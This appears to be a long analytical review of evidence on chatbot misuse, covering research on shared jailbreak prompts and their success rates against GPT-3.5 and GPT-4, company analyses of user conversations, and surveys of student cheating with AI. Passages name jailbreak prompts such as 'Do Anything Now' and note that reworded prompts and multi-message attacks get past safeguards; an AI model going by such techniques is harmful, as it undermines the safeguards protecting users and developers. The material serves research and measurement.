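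Shen and colleagues take the large number of one-time posters as a sign that most are amateurs. This is plausible, and consistent with the comments under the posts, which often discuss whether the prompt works. But how often someone posts is weak evidence of skill. A security engineer may post one prompt and never return, and one person may post under several names.

The people who post are also a small part of the audience. In 2023 r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members, and 183 accounts, a little over 1%, contributed prompts to the collection. The other members may have copied prompts every day or never tried one. JailbreakChat came closer to recording use, because visitors could vote on how well prompts worked, but a vote doesn't show how often somebody used the prompt or what for. In WildChat, the seven most common copied prompts appear in fewer than 1% of conversations, so a prompt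 can be well known among enthusiasts but rare in ordinary use.

### How a prompt spreads

Users copy and adapt each other's prompts. Shen and colleagues measured how many characters would have to change to turn one prompt into another, and used this to sort the 1,405 prompts into 131 groups of similar texts. They call these groups "communities", although they consist of prompts rather than people. Most groups had fewer than nine prompts, which were shared by an average of two accounts over 42 days. In the larger groups, the average was 24 accounts over 208 days.

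One explanation, suggested by Shen and colleagues, is that users pass on the prompts that work. Their tests on GPT-3.5 support this only in part, because many effective prompts evidently never caught on. Prompts from the large groups succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, against 64.4% for a sample from the small groups. The difference is clearer in the share of prompts that succeeded more than 95% of the time, which was 27% for the large groups and 12% for the small-group sample.

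A typical prompt appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites about 23 days later. A group of prompts called "Anarchy" started on Discord and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit, apparently because Discord members had asked each other not to post the prompts in public, where OpenAI might notice them. The secrecy did not last, since 72 users sent WildChat a prompt nicknamed "Alphabreak", which is one of the group's characteristic words.

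Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord together accounted for at least 62% of new jailbreak prompts every month. From September, websites supplied more than 75%, mainly because of FlowGPT. Shen and colleagues say users had begun to offer prompts packaged with a chatbot on websites, and to use the forums more for promotion.

If so many of FlowGPT's "jailbreaks" were role-plays, as the recheck by Piet and colleagues suggests, some of the shift may have come from new people writing erotic scenarios rather than from forum members changing sites. The account numbers fit this. The accounts that shared jailbreak prompts on each source add up to 838, only 35 more than the 803 different accounts in the whole collection, so very few posted on more than one source. However, people often use different names on different sites, so forum members who moved would look like newcomers.

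### How well the prompts worked in 2023

Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts, five from each of the 11 largest groups. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 kinds of request that OpenAI then prohibited, from malware to legal advice. They asked every question with every prompt five times, for a total of 107,250 tests. An attempt succeeded if the reply answered the question rather than just describing the subject. Unlike the toxicity filters used for WildChat, this criterion also counts politely worded answers.

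The most effective prompt succeeded 99.8% of the time on GPT-3.5. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of these had been online for more than 240 days.

GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the questions without any jailbreak prompt, so the average of 68.5% with one overstates the prompts' effect. The prompts raised the success rate from 5.3% to 51.7% for questions about illegal activity, but lowered it from 96.7% to 89.6% for political lobbying. Shen and colleagues call lobbying the most vulnerable of the 13 areas, but the model had hardly any guardrail there to begin with. Some jailbreak prompts led the model to refuse. Given one that was apparently written for erotic role-play, GPT-3.5 turned down a request for campaign emails, replying, "My sole purpose is satisfying men's desires, not writing email campaigns."

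The researchers repeated the test on two later versions of GPT-3.5.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Question alone | Average with a jailbreak prompt | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

After the November update, 39 of the 55 prompts (71%) worked less than 10% of the time. On average, asking a forbidden question directly now worked better than using a jailbreak prompt. GPT-3.5 would not even work out 1 + 1 when the sum came with one of the prompts that had stopped working, so Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. The safeguard seems to have reacted to the prompts themselves, since the model answered questions asked without them as often as before. Reworded prompts often got past it.

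The June result is harder to reconcile with WildChat, where toxic replies fell sharply after OpenAI's update of June 27. The June version tested here is presumably the model that users received that day, yet jailbreak prompts worked on it almost as well as before. The two studies measured different things, and OpenAI may have made the model's language cleaner without making it refuse much more often. In that case both results could be right, but the fall in toxic replies would be poor evidence that jailbreaking had become harder in June.

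Shared jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), one and a half times the average for the other prompts in the collection, and they grew longer over the year. Length made no clear difference to whether a prompt worked.

The prompts also changed more slowly than talk of an arms race suggests. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of prompts from early 2023 and tested it on prompts from the following nine months. The share of jailbreak prompts it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. However, the researchers drew most of the test prompts from JailbreakChat rather than from records of use. They gave more weight to prompts with many votes or a recent surge of votes, as a guess at what people would have chosen on each day.

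### Why people write jailbreak prompts

The best evidence on motives comes from interviews that Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) conducted for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. They interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, approaching those most active in online discussions and asking each to suggest others. The group included research scientists, students, an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

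Most participants attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. A typical attempt took between 15 minutes and an afternoon. Many were also worried about harm, and one wanted to show that OpenAI did not have its technology under control. A few attacked models for a living, and another hoped to be hired to do it. Many also mentioned attention. About 100,000 people saw one participant's post of a rap song that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*.

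The creator of one version of "Do Anything Now", an early jailbreak prompt, told Business Insider that it was fun to see whether he could get past the filters and how popular his post would become. JailbreakChat's founder gave a similar reason, telling Fortune (2023) that getting an answer the model would otherwise refuse was like unlocking the next level of a video game.

Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, but their method made this result likely. They studied people who shared their attacks openly, and they acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. The interviews also ended before February 2023, the date of the first posts that Shen's group collected from r/ChatGPTJailbreak and JailbreakChat. One participant thought that only perhaps a dozen people were active, all on Twitter. The thousands who joined forums after these early users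 may have had different motives.

Sexual content is common in the prompts, from FlowGPT's role-plays to the three prompts with sexual nicknames that dominate the copied jailbreaks in WildChat, but it doesn't appear among the motives in the interviews. Embarrassment could explain some of this gap, since few people would volunteer such a motive to a researcher on a recorded video call. The interviews also recruited people who were already discussing their attacks in public, which could explain some of it too.

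There is less evidence of protest against refusals as a motive. Inie and colleagues don't list it either, although they labelled some interview passages "censorship" and "unwanted safety" before leaving those labels out of their categories. An anonymous opinion piece, RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, does protest on behalf of people who "feel locked out of meaningful control over the tools they pay for", but one angry article can't show how many forum members agree.

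Security work motivates a more professional group. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with people who study red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Some wanted to make models safer or to fill technical gaps, one assessed models against the European Union's AI Act, and others had become interested through competitions. One participant had found that attackers may hide their intentions and spread an attack over several messages. A collection of single ready-made prompts will miss most such attempts.

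### The Reddit ban and after

By December 2025, r/ChatGPTJailbreak had more than 229,000 users, about 17 times its membership in 2023. Reddit then banned it without warning, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), a small technology news site. Reddit cited Rule 8, which covers interference with the normal use of Reddit, and gave no further explanation. Some users guessed that the prompts might cause trouble for Reddit's data-sharing agreements with companies such as OpenAI.

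In the same week, users noticed that X, formerly Twitter, was changing its rules. The terms in force from January 15, 2026 list "jailbreaking" as a form of misuse, and the 2024 terms did not, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. Users who break the rule can lose their accounts.

Timing is the only evidence for PiunikaWeb's suggestion that the major platforms may be coordinating, and the two measures do different things. X prohibits attempts to get around its own controls, which would include those on its chatbot, Grok. This resembles the bans OpenAI and Anthropic already had, and the wording does not obviously cover someone who posts a prompt for another company's chatbot. Reddit closed a forum where people discussed jailbreaking any company's chatbot.

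Some members moved to Discord, and others took their prompts to decentralised sites. In 2026 the website-checking service URLert recorded a forum with the same name as the banned subreddit. It runs on Lemmy, software for hosting independent Reddit-style forums, and its members discuss ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It gets little traffic, ranking around 1.8 millionth among websites. Other groups have formed on Telegram. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* cites a report about one of them by the news site 404 Media.

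RoboRhythms argues that the ban will not stop jailbreaking but will make it harder to monitor. The argument has some merit, since a company can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about, and Inie and colleagues noted that the best-known public collections of jailbreaks had been useful to model developers. But the slow spread of the "Anarchy" prompts suggests that closed groups also keep prompts from casual users, in that case for more than three months. Which effect is larger depends on how many of the 229,000 followed the enthusiasts to their new forums and how many stopped looking for jailbreaks.

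The move also makes the 2023 count harder to repeat. Shen and colleagues could take Reddit posts from public archives. On Discord, they searched a directory for servers associated with ChatGPT, looked at the 20 with the most members, and found six with channels for collecting prompts. The same search today would miss any server that had left the directory or stayed small.

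## Analyses that AI companies run on their own users' conversations

AI companies have better evidence of misuse than any public archive or forum, because they can see the conversations people have with their chatbots. These include conversations where someone pastes in a jailbreak prompt from a private Discord server, or where a student has Claude write her essay and would never share the link. The companies seldom let outsiders read these conversations. Instead, they use language models to sort them, then publish some of the totals.

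### How Anthropic Insights works

Anthropic analyzes its users' conversations with a tool called Anthropic Insights, known as Clio until 2026. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. An analyst chooses a sample of conversations and writes a question about them, such as "What task is the user working on?" Claude reads each conversation and writes a short answer, leaving out names and other private details.

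Another program turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts the answers into groups by these numbers. "Solving integrals for a problem set" and "help with calculus homework" would probably end up together, although they have no words in common. Claude reads examples from each group, writes a title and description for it, and arranges the groups under broader headings. For questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether Claude refused a request, the tool only has to count the answers.

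The analyst never sees the conversations, only the descriptions and totals. To protect privacy further, the tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, and Claude removes descriptions that might identify someone. Tamkin and colleagues checked the results for 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final groups.

Anthropic later commissioned an outside test, described in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Privacy researchers at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 worth of Claude use to try to identify people from a set of groups that Anthropic was about to publish. They couldn't identify anyone, although they linked one group to a popular open-source program by its distinctive wording.

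The method cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations in 2024, so a company can analyse far more conversations than its staff could read. But its privacy rules exclude groups below a minimum size, which limits what it can reveal about misuse. It can pick up a thousand students asking for the same kind of essay, but not one person with a new jailbreak technique. Anthropic removes the minimum sizes when its safety staff use the tool to find abusive accounts and mistakes in its filters, but it doesn't publish those results in full.

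### What the 94% accuracy figure covers

Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 conversations that a language model had written on known topics. The tool assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Real conversations are probably harder to sort than ones a model writes to fit a single topic, because a real user may move from a lab report to holiday plans. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, cover more than one topic, but the tool puts each of them in a single group.

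More importantly for the study of misuse, the 94% applies only to topics. Anthropic warns that the original tests did not cover judgments about how the model behaved or how the user felt, and that nobody should cite the accuracy figures to support such judgments. The researchers tested questions such as whether a conversation is about chemistry. It is much harder to judge whether a student is trying to avoid doing the work, and Claude could be much less accurate at it.

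### Why 47% is not a cheating rate

Anthropic's best-known study of students, published in April 2025, depends on this harder kind of judgment. The company started with a million conversations from an 18-day period, all from accounts with university email addresses, and kept the 574,740 about academic work. It sorted these by whether the student wanted a problem solved or content produced, and by whether the student worked through the task with Claude or made a direct request. About 47% were direct requests.

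Some of the direct requests look like cheating. An economics teacher's blog post, *Anthropic on how university students are using generative AI* (2025), quotes the examples that worried Anthropic. Students asked Claude to answer English-language test questions and multiple-choice questions on machine learning, and to rewrite marketing and business texts to avoid plagiarism detection. The rewriting is the most suspicious, because a student with permission to use a text has little reason to disguise it. The test questions could have come from practice papers.

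Anthropic noted that many other direct requests serve learning, such as questions about a concept or requests for a study guide. Some of the collaborative conversations may also be cheating. Anthropic gave the example of a student who has Claude solve probability homework with explanations. This can take several messages, but Claude still does much of the thinking, and if the teacher has banned AI from the assignment, the student is breaking that rule regardless of the number of messages.

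The true rate of cheating is 0.47*d* + 0.53*c*, where *d* is the share of direct conversations that are cheating and *c* is the share of collaborative ones. The study couldn't measure either share, so the table shows the rate for three pairs of invented values.

| Cheating among direct conversations | Cheating among collaborative conversations | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5.8% |
| 40% | 10% | 24.1% |
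| 80% | 40% | 58.8% |

All three are compatible with Anthropic's figures. The economics teacher tries to narrow the range by ranking the four styles of use, with direct requests for content as the most likely to be cheating and collaborative problem-solving as the least. Each style made up between 23% and 29% of conversations, and the two direct ones add up to about 47%, so direct requests for content must be about 23% or 24%. This isn't a reliable upper limit either, because the teacher expects students who disguise essays from plagiarism checkers to do so through collaborative requests for content, while Anthropic found much the same thing among the direct ones.

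The 47% is also a share of conversations, not students. A student who asks ten quick questions in separate conversations counts ten times, so the share of students who mostly make direct requests could be well below 47%.

The sample has other problems. According to The Decoder, Anthropic acknowledged that the sample leaned towards early adopters and could include university staff. It also left out anyone using a private email address, as students might do if they didn't want their university to know.

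Anthropic also classified what Claude was doing by Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank mental tasks from remembering facts up to creating something new. Claude was creating in 39.8% of conversations and analysing in 30.2%, but remembering in only 1.8%. Anthropic's blog post describes this as the most worrying result, because students seem to be handing over the hardest part of their work. That may be right, but the percentages describe only Claude's part of the work. A student who asks for ten practice questions and answers them herself has had Claude create something, but she has probably learned more than a student who asked Claude to recall a date.

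### Schoolwork in ChatGPT

Many more students use ChatGPT than Claude. In April 2025, when Anthropic published its study, ChatGPT was receiving more than ten times as many visitors as Claude, according to an estimate cited in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model sorted the messages into 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context.

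Requests for tutoring or teaching made up 10.2% of messages. At that rate, the approximately 18 billion messages users were sending each week by July 2025 would include about 1.8 billion such requests. In 2024, more than 7% of Claude conversations concerned teaching and learning, according to Anthropic's blog post *Clio* (2024). By November 2025, educational tasks had reached about 15%, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Anthropic may have defined the two categories differently, which could account for some of the apparent growth.

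None of the 24 ChatGPT categories is for cheating or homework. A request to answer a homework question might count under tutoring, mathematical calculation or a search for specific information. Chatterji and colleagues report that in about two thirds of writing requests, users ask ChatGPT to work on text they have supplied, which suggests that most people write their own first drafts. The true share who supply their own text could be lower, because the two thirds includes "argument or summary generation", which seems the most likely category for a request to write an essay from scratch.

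The sample also excludes many of the people and conversations most relevant to misuse. Chatterji and colleagues left out users who said they were under 18, which removes most school pupils, and banned accounts, which removes some of the worst offenders. They also left out deleted conversations, and students who have a chatbot write an essay have an obvious reason to delete theirs.

Chatterji and colleagues found that games and role-play made up only 0.4% of ChatGPT messages. This is more evidence that WildChat, which contains many stories and role-plays, is not typical of ordinary use. The comparison is rough because they count fiction separately, as a kind of writing.

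OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (August 2026) reports that Americans send more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework at the peak of the school year, and more than 180 million a week even in summer. People aged 18 to 21 account for about 25% of the users and 30% of the messages. The other users could be anyone from school pupils to parents checking a child's work.

The report presents most of this use as studying. OpenAI found up to 70 million conversations a week in which people of all ages tested their own knowledge. Of these, 63% involved checking an answer, 58% included the learner's own attempt and 51% included a request for practice. But OpenAI selected these conversations because they looked like self-testing, so the percentages don't describe other conversations about homework. Even checking an answer can be cheating if the question is on a graded take-home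 quiz.

It is also impossible to calculate what share of schoolwork is self-testing, because the 70 million are conversations, apparently from all countries, while the 460 million are messages from the United States. OpenAI acknowledges that its analysis does not yet establish how much of the homework traffic is productive practice and how much is people looking for a quick answer.

### What the school calendar can show

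The summer drop at least confirms that OpenAI is measuring schoolwork. Its classifier may wrongly count some messages that have nothing to do with school, such as an adult's idle question about the Civil War. If people send these at a steady rate all year, there can be no more than about 180 million of them a week, the summer total. At least 61% of the messages at the peak would then be linked to the school year. The true share of schoolwork is probably higher, since some students take summer courses.

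But seasonal changes in traffic don't show whether students are cheating or using ChatGPT with permission. Traffic would rise in September and fall in June whether every teacher set exercises to do with ChatGPT or every student copied answers from it. OpenAI also found that schoolwork messages increase on Sunday evenings, when one would expect students to do homework due on Monday, whether or not they are cheating.

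Traffic during exams would be better evidence of cheating. If a university forbids chatbots in an online exam and its students' chatbot use jumps during the exam, there are few innocent explanations. Companies could look for such jumps in their own records, at least for students who use accounts linked to a university.

Outside researchers can study seasonal changes in chatbot use without a company's help, because web traffic and search data show the same summer dip. *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) uses this dip to test whether students learn less in places with heavy school use of ChatGPT. The study measures visits to OpenAI's websites in 15 American states and Google searches for "chatgpt" in all states and in metropolitan areas. It treats the places where visits or searches fell most in the summers of 2023 and 2024 as those where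 students used ChatGPT most for school.

The study then compares test scores from the same year in places with large and small dips. Schools everywhere were still recovering from the pandemic, so comparing scores before and after ChatGPT's release would have mixed up the effects of ChatGPT and the recovery. As a check, the study runs the same comparison for pupils in grades 3 to 8, the youngest of whom are unlikely to have used ChatGPT for schoolwork. If their scores also differed, something other than ChatGPT would probably be responsible.

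The study finds almost no effect for high-school students. The results are similar across subjects and for strong and weak students. This is some evidence that chatbots had not caused a general collapse in learning by 2024, but not that students weren't cheating. The study points out that other students' useful study with ChatGPT may have offset the harm from avoiding schoolwork, or that avoiding the work may have made little difference to test scores.

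The summer dip in searches is also an imperfect measure of what high-school students do. Searches in a college town will fall in summer partly because the college students have gone home, and regular users may open the app without searching for it. ChatGPT use has also grown since the period studied, so any effect on test scores could now be easier to detect. Chatterji and colleagues put its traffic at 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a year later.

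### Outside researchers and Claude's traffic

Anthropic (2026) ran a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of its users' conversations. The groups were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied conversations from Claude.ai, and METR studied ones from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic ran the analyses and gave the researchers the results, but not the conversations. It left out business customers and programs that connect directly to its models.

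Some results revealed violations of Anthropic's rules, such as a group of people seeking advice on a prohibited activity. Anthropic shared most of these, but withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards, though not of what they were trying to do. The table shows how much Anthropic redacted or removed, according to its appendix.

| Research group | Share of groups redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
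|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The percentages in the last column could be higher or lower than the rate of successful jailbreaks. Anthropic's staff were also checking for privacy problems and poor-quality results, and the totals may include groups they removed for those reasons. A group's description also may not fit every conversation in it. If Anthropic redacted a group because some of its users had bypassed a guardrail, all the group's conversations count towards the percentage. Jailbreaks in groups with harmless descriptions aren't counted.

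Anthropic has published the results that the researchers received, so anyone can search them for groups about coursework or testing the model's limits. The results are less useful for studying jailbreak techniques, because Anthropic removed those.

Of the three studies, Stanford's is the most relevant to how students work. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) reports that the user led the work, with Claude assisting, in 72% of conversations, and it identifies a distinct group of users who asked Claude to explain and teach. The 72% can't be compared directly with the 47% of direct requests in the student study, because the two figures measure different things in different populations. A user can also lead the work and still be cheating, as when a student tells Claude what to argue, which novel to quote and how long to make an essay she was supposed to write herself.

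Users also usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. This too is ambiguous for schoolwork, because a student may rewrite a draft after thinking about it or just change a few phrases to hide its source from the teacher.

The Stanford study also looked at "friction", meaning anything that went wrong between the user and Claude. *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, an article on the pilot by the compliance company Captain Compliance, reports friction in 49.7% of conversations. In 38.6% of those, the friction came from Claude, through a mistake, a lack of ability or a refusal. That is about 19% of all conversations, but the share involving refusals is unknown. Users tried to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. Rewording a refused request to get past a guardrail would presumably count as trying to recover, as would correcting Claude's arithmetic.

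Oxford's early results are more relevant to guardrail probing. Users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. Many people may treat a refusal as negotiable, and some of them may go on to attempt jailbreaks. But the result combines refusals with disagreements, and a user who insists that Claude has misread a poem isn't testing any rule. A user may also be right to object to a refusal if Claude's rules allow the request.

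The direction of causation is also uncertain, because users who are already pushing may provoke more refusals. To tell, the researchers would need to know what happened first and what the user had asked for. METR's study is about how much time programmers save, so it provides little evidence about misuse.

The pilot also showed that a badly worded question can easily produce misleading results. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check Claude's answers. Some questions worked well there but produced misleading groups with real Claude traffic, which contains less casual chat and fiction. Anthropic removed all results for one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had caused errors in Claude's answers. Anthropic says such errors are hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations.

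### Labels that make misuse look worse

Anthropic warned the researchers that the tool's descriptions tend to exaggerate harm. This is partly because the instructions call for clear descriptions of harmful behaviour and slightly favour groups that provide them. Claude also tends to find a problem when asked to look for one. It may describe a conversation about a legal question as "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence".

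The bias makes sense for a safety team, which would rather read a few innocent groups than miss a dangerous one, but it is a serious problem for anyone counting misuse. If an analyst asks which rule the user was trying to break and doesn't allow "none" as an answer, Claude will name a rule for every conversation, even one about a recipe. Anthropic advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to run a separate classifier first and look only at the conversations it flags.

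The size of a group is unreliable even when its description is fair. K-means must assign every answer to a group, so it may split requests for essays among several groups or combine them with requests for cover letters. Running the tool twice on the same conversations produces different groups. For these reasons, Anthropic says the groups can't be used to measure how common a harm is. It recommends counting the answers to fixed questions and using the groups only to see what each answer covers.

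By this standard, the 47% is a better number than the size of the plagiarism group would be, because it comes from sorting conversations into fixed styles of use. The existence of the plagiarism group still implies that more than a few accounts made requests of roughly that kind, since the tool drops small groups.

Fixed questions also produce errors, and someone would have to read a sample of conversations to correct for them. Chatterji and colleagues avoided reading private messages by comparing their classifiers with human judgments on WildChat. This is a reasonable compromise for broad topics, but it would be weak for cheating because even a human reader of WildChat can't tell whether a student had permission.

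### What companies choose to publish

Captain Compliance complains that when AI companies report on their own users, they decide which questions to ask, which findings to emphasise and which results to publish. Anthropic concedes part of this, writing that companies often use these analyses to answer their own questions instead of outside researchers'. Tamkin and colleagues write that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data, even when doing so would serve the public interest.

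OpenAI's report on learning breaks down self-testing conversations into five kinds of behaviour, but doesn't do the same for conversations with people who only wanted the answer. The company can evidently detect whether a learner has made an attempt, since it reports the share for self-testing. Applying the same test to all 460 million weekly messages would give a rough idea of how many people skip the attempt, although it wouldn't show how many of them were breaking a rule.

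The complaint applies less well to Anthropic's student study, because Anthropic included the examples of test answers and disguised texts when it could have left them out for better publicity. But Anthropic still chose the 18 days, the categories and the examples, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

The pilot partly solves this. Anthropic could review the researchers' work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that might help people break its rules, and the researchers were free to publish unflattering results. But Anthropic picked groups it already knew, paid for the analyses and checked every description before handing it over. Captain Compliance concludes that the researchers were independent but the data environment was not, which seems fair.

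None of the three groups made cheating or jailbreaking its main subject. A future study could ask Claude whether the user says the work is for a grade, whether the user mentions a rule against AI, and whether the user rewrites a request after a refusal. Claude could answer "can't tell" to any of these questions. The totals would be too low because students rarely say they are cheating, but outside researchers would at least have chosen the questions. Anthropic found the programme slow and expensive to run and is considering whether to expand it.

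## Surveys of students and teachers about cheating

Researchers can ask students whether their teacher allowed a chatbot, which students usually know and chat logs seldom show. Surveys also reach students who use private accounts, several chatbots or none at all. But the answers depend heavily on the question. For *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025. In that survey, 54% said they had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork, and 10% said they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, but neither figure is a cheating rate because both can include permitted use. Another 59% figure, for teens who said students at their school regularly used chatbots to cheat, measures their impression of other students rather than how many cheat.

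### Students' own use

In the Pew survey, 48% of teenagers said they had used a chatbot to research a topic for school, 43% to solve a math problem and 35% to edit something they had written. All of these uses can be legitimate, and the amount of use doesn't reliably show cheating either. A pupil who used a chatbot only once, to cheat in a final exam, would be among the 23% who said they did "a little" of their schoolwork with one.

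Use has grown quickly, though probably less than the headline figures imply. The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) compares the 54% with a 2024 Pew survey in which 26% of teenagers said they had used ChatGPT for schoolwork. Because the 2024 figure covered only ChatGPT, a pupil who used only Microsoft's Copilot could truthfully have answered no that year and yes in 2025.

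Other surveys produce much higher figures. The College Board, which runs the SAT entrance exam, reports that 84% of American high-school students used generative AI tools for schoolwork. "Generative AI tools" is a broader term than "chatbots", so a student whose word processor rewrites her sentences might report using generative AI tools but not chatbots. Pew's sample also includes 13-year-olds, many of whom are not yet in high school.

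Results from British surveys vary almost as much. In the Higher Education Policy Institute's 2026 survey, 95% of full-time undergraduates reported using AI, according to The Decoder. The share who reported none of the uses on the institute's list fell from 34% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 5% in 2026. Some of the latest drop may be because the institute added uses to the list in 2026, including company for lonely students.

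However, almost a third of the more than 6,000 UK university students surveyed by Edinburgh Napier University said they did not use AI in their studies, according to Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026). A student who uses AI only to chat when she is lonely would count as a user in the institute's survey but not in Edinburgh Napier's. There are probably too few such students to explain a gap of more than 25 percentage points, so the two surveys may also have reached different kinds of students.

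### Students' own cheating

Answers to questions about cheating vary even more. The highest rates come from questions about cheating of any kind, with or without AI. Piedmont Exedra's *High school cheating increase from ChatGPT?* (2024) describes one such survey by Stanford researchers, and Sarat (2026), in *47% of Harvard seniors admit to cheating*, argues that cheating long predates ChatGPT. Other researchers ask only about AI. *Adapting University Policies for Generative AI* (2025) cites a 2024 survey by Paustian and Slinger that distinguishes several uses of AI. Kapoor interviewed Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, who led the large study of American undergraduates published in *Science*.

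| Who answered | What they reported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students at 40 US high schools, autumn 2023 | Cheating of any kind | 60–70% | Piedmont Exedra |
| Harvard seniors | Cheating | 47% | Sarat |
| Students in Paustian and Slinger's survey | Using AI to answer exam or quiz questions | 39% | *Adapting University Policies for Generative AI* |
| The same students | Having AI write entire assignments | 7% | *Adapting University Policies for Generative AI* |
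| AI users at 20 US research universities, spring 2024 | Using AI to cheat | At least 9% | Kapoor |
| Habitual AI users at UK universities | Using AI "most of the time" or "always" when they knew it was forbidden | 5.2% | Times Higher Education |

These results are compatible. A Harvard senior who copied a friend's problem set in her first year and has never used a chatbot could be part of the 47%, but she wouldn't count in the last four rows.

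The percentages also refer to different groups. About two thirds of the students in Chirikov's study used AI, so 9% of users is about 6% of all students. The base for Paustian and Slinger's 39% is less clear. *Adapting University Policies for Generative AI* presents it as a share of all the students surveyed, of whom 46.9% used chatbots in their coursework. That would mean more than four fifths of the users had consulted a chatbot on an exam or quiz, which seems too high. If 39% is a share of the users, about 18% of all students had done so. Some of those quizzes may also have been open-book.

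The headline on the Edinburgh Napier survey says that most students "deny using AI when forbidden", and 67% of the users did say they wouldn't use AI on an assessment if told not to. The other third did not rule it out. If the 67% and the 5.2% come from the same question, about 28% of users gave an answer in between, such as "sometimes". Counting everyone who did not rule it out would put the rate of forbidden use at about 33%, more than six times the 5.2%.

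The rate rises further when researchers ask about willingness instead of acts. *To cheat or not to cheat?* describes a survey of 1,045 students who rated their agreement with statements about AI and dishonesty from 1 to 7. Half averaged 5 or more, and 70.8% gave at least a 5 to the statement about letting AI complete most of their tasks. These ratings don't show how many students had actually cheated, though, and 68.1% of the students used AI at least daily. According to the paper, the results describe intensive users and not undergraduates generally.

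Some researchers, including the Stanford group, avoid the word "cheating". *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) left it off its list of uses because students might be reluctant to describe themselves as dishonest. This probably makes the answers more honest, but the researchers then have to decide for themselves which acts count as cheating.

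### How indirect questions work

Students may not admit to cheating even in an anonymous survey, so Chirikov and his coauthors used an indirect method, which lets researchers estimate how many students cheat without finding out whether any particular student does. He doesn't name the method in the interview, but the list experiment is a well-known example of this type.

In a list experiment, the researchers divide students into two groups at random. Those in the first group see four harmless statements, such as "I have used AI to plan a trip", and report how many are true of them, but not which ones. Those in the second group see the same four statements and a fifth, "I have used AI on an assignment when it was not allowed". Since the groups should otherwise be alike, the difference between their average answers gives an estimate of how many students have cheated:

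share who cheated = average count in the second group − average count in the first group

If the averages are 2.19 and 2.10, the difference is 0.09, so about 9% of students have cheated. A student in the second group who answers "three" doesn't reveal whether she has cheated, because the researchers can't tell which three statements she means. Only a student who answers "five" reveals that she has cheated, so researchers choose harmless statements that are unlikely to all be true of the same person.

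However, the harmless statements add noise. Suppose the students' counts have a standard deviation of 1, so they typically differ from the average by about one statement. With 1,000 students in each group, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so if the result is 9%, the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to 18%. Splitting the roughly 63,000 AI users in Chirikov's study into two equal groups would reduce the margin to about 1.6 points.

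A coin can serve the same purpose. Each student tosses one in private, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 54.5% say yes, about 50 points come from students who tossed heads, and the other 4.5 from the half who answered truthfully. The estimate is again 9% (4.5 ÷ 50).

### Why the 9% is probably too low now

Indirect questions make it easier for embarrassed students to admit cheating, but they don't capture cheating by students who don't know they broke a rule. Chirikov calls the 9% conservative because students "still had to recognize when their use was not allowed". A student who had a chatbot rewrite her essay and thought of it as proofreading would not have counted it as cheating.

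The answers, from the spring of 2024, are also old for this subject. Chirikov says the survey feels as if it came "from a past life already". He believes that chatbots were less capable then and that students used them less.

Cheating could rise as students use AI more often, since 26% of daily users said they had used it to cheat, compared with 7% of monthly users. If those rates held and AI users were now half daily and half monthly, the overall rate would be 16.5%. But Chirikov doesn't know whether frequent use leads students to cheat or whether students who are inclined to cheat use AI more often. If dishonest students were the first to use AI every day, the rate among daily users would fall as more honest students joined them, and the overall rate might hardly change.

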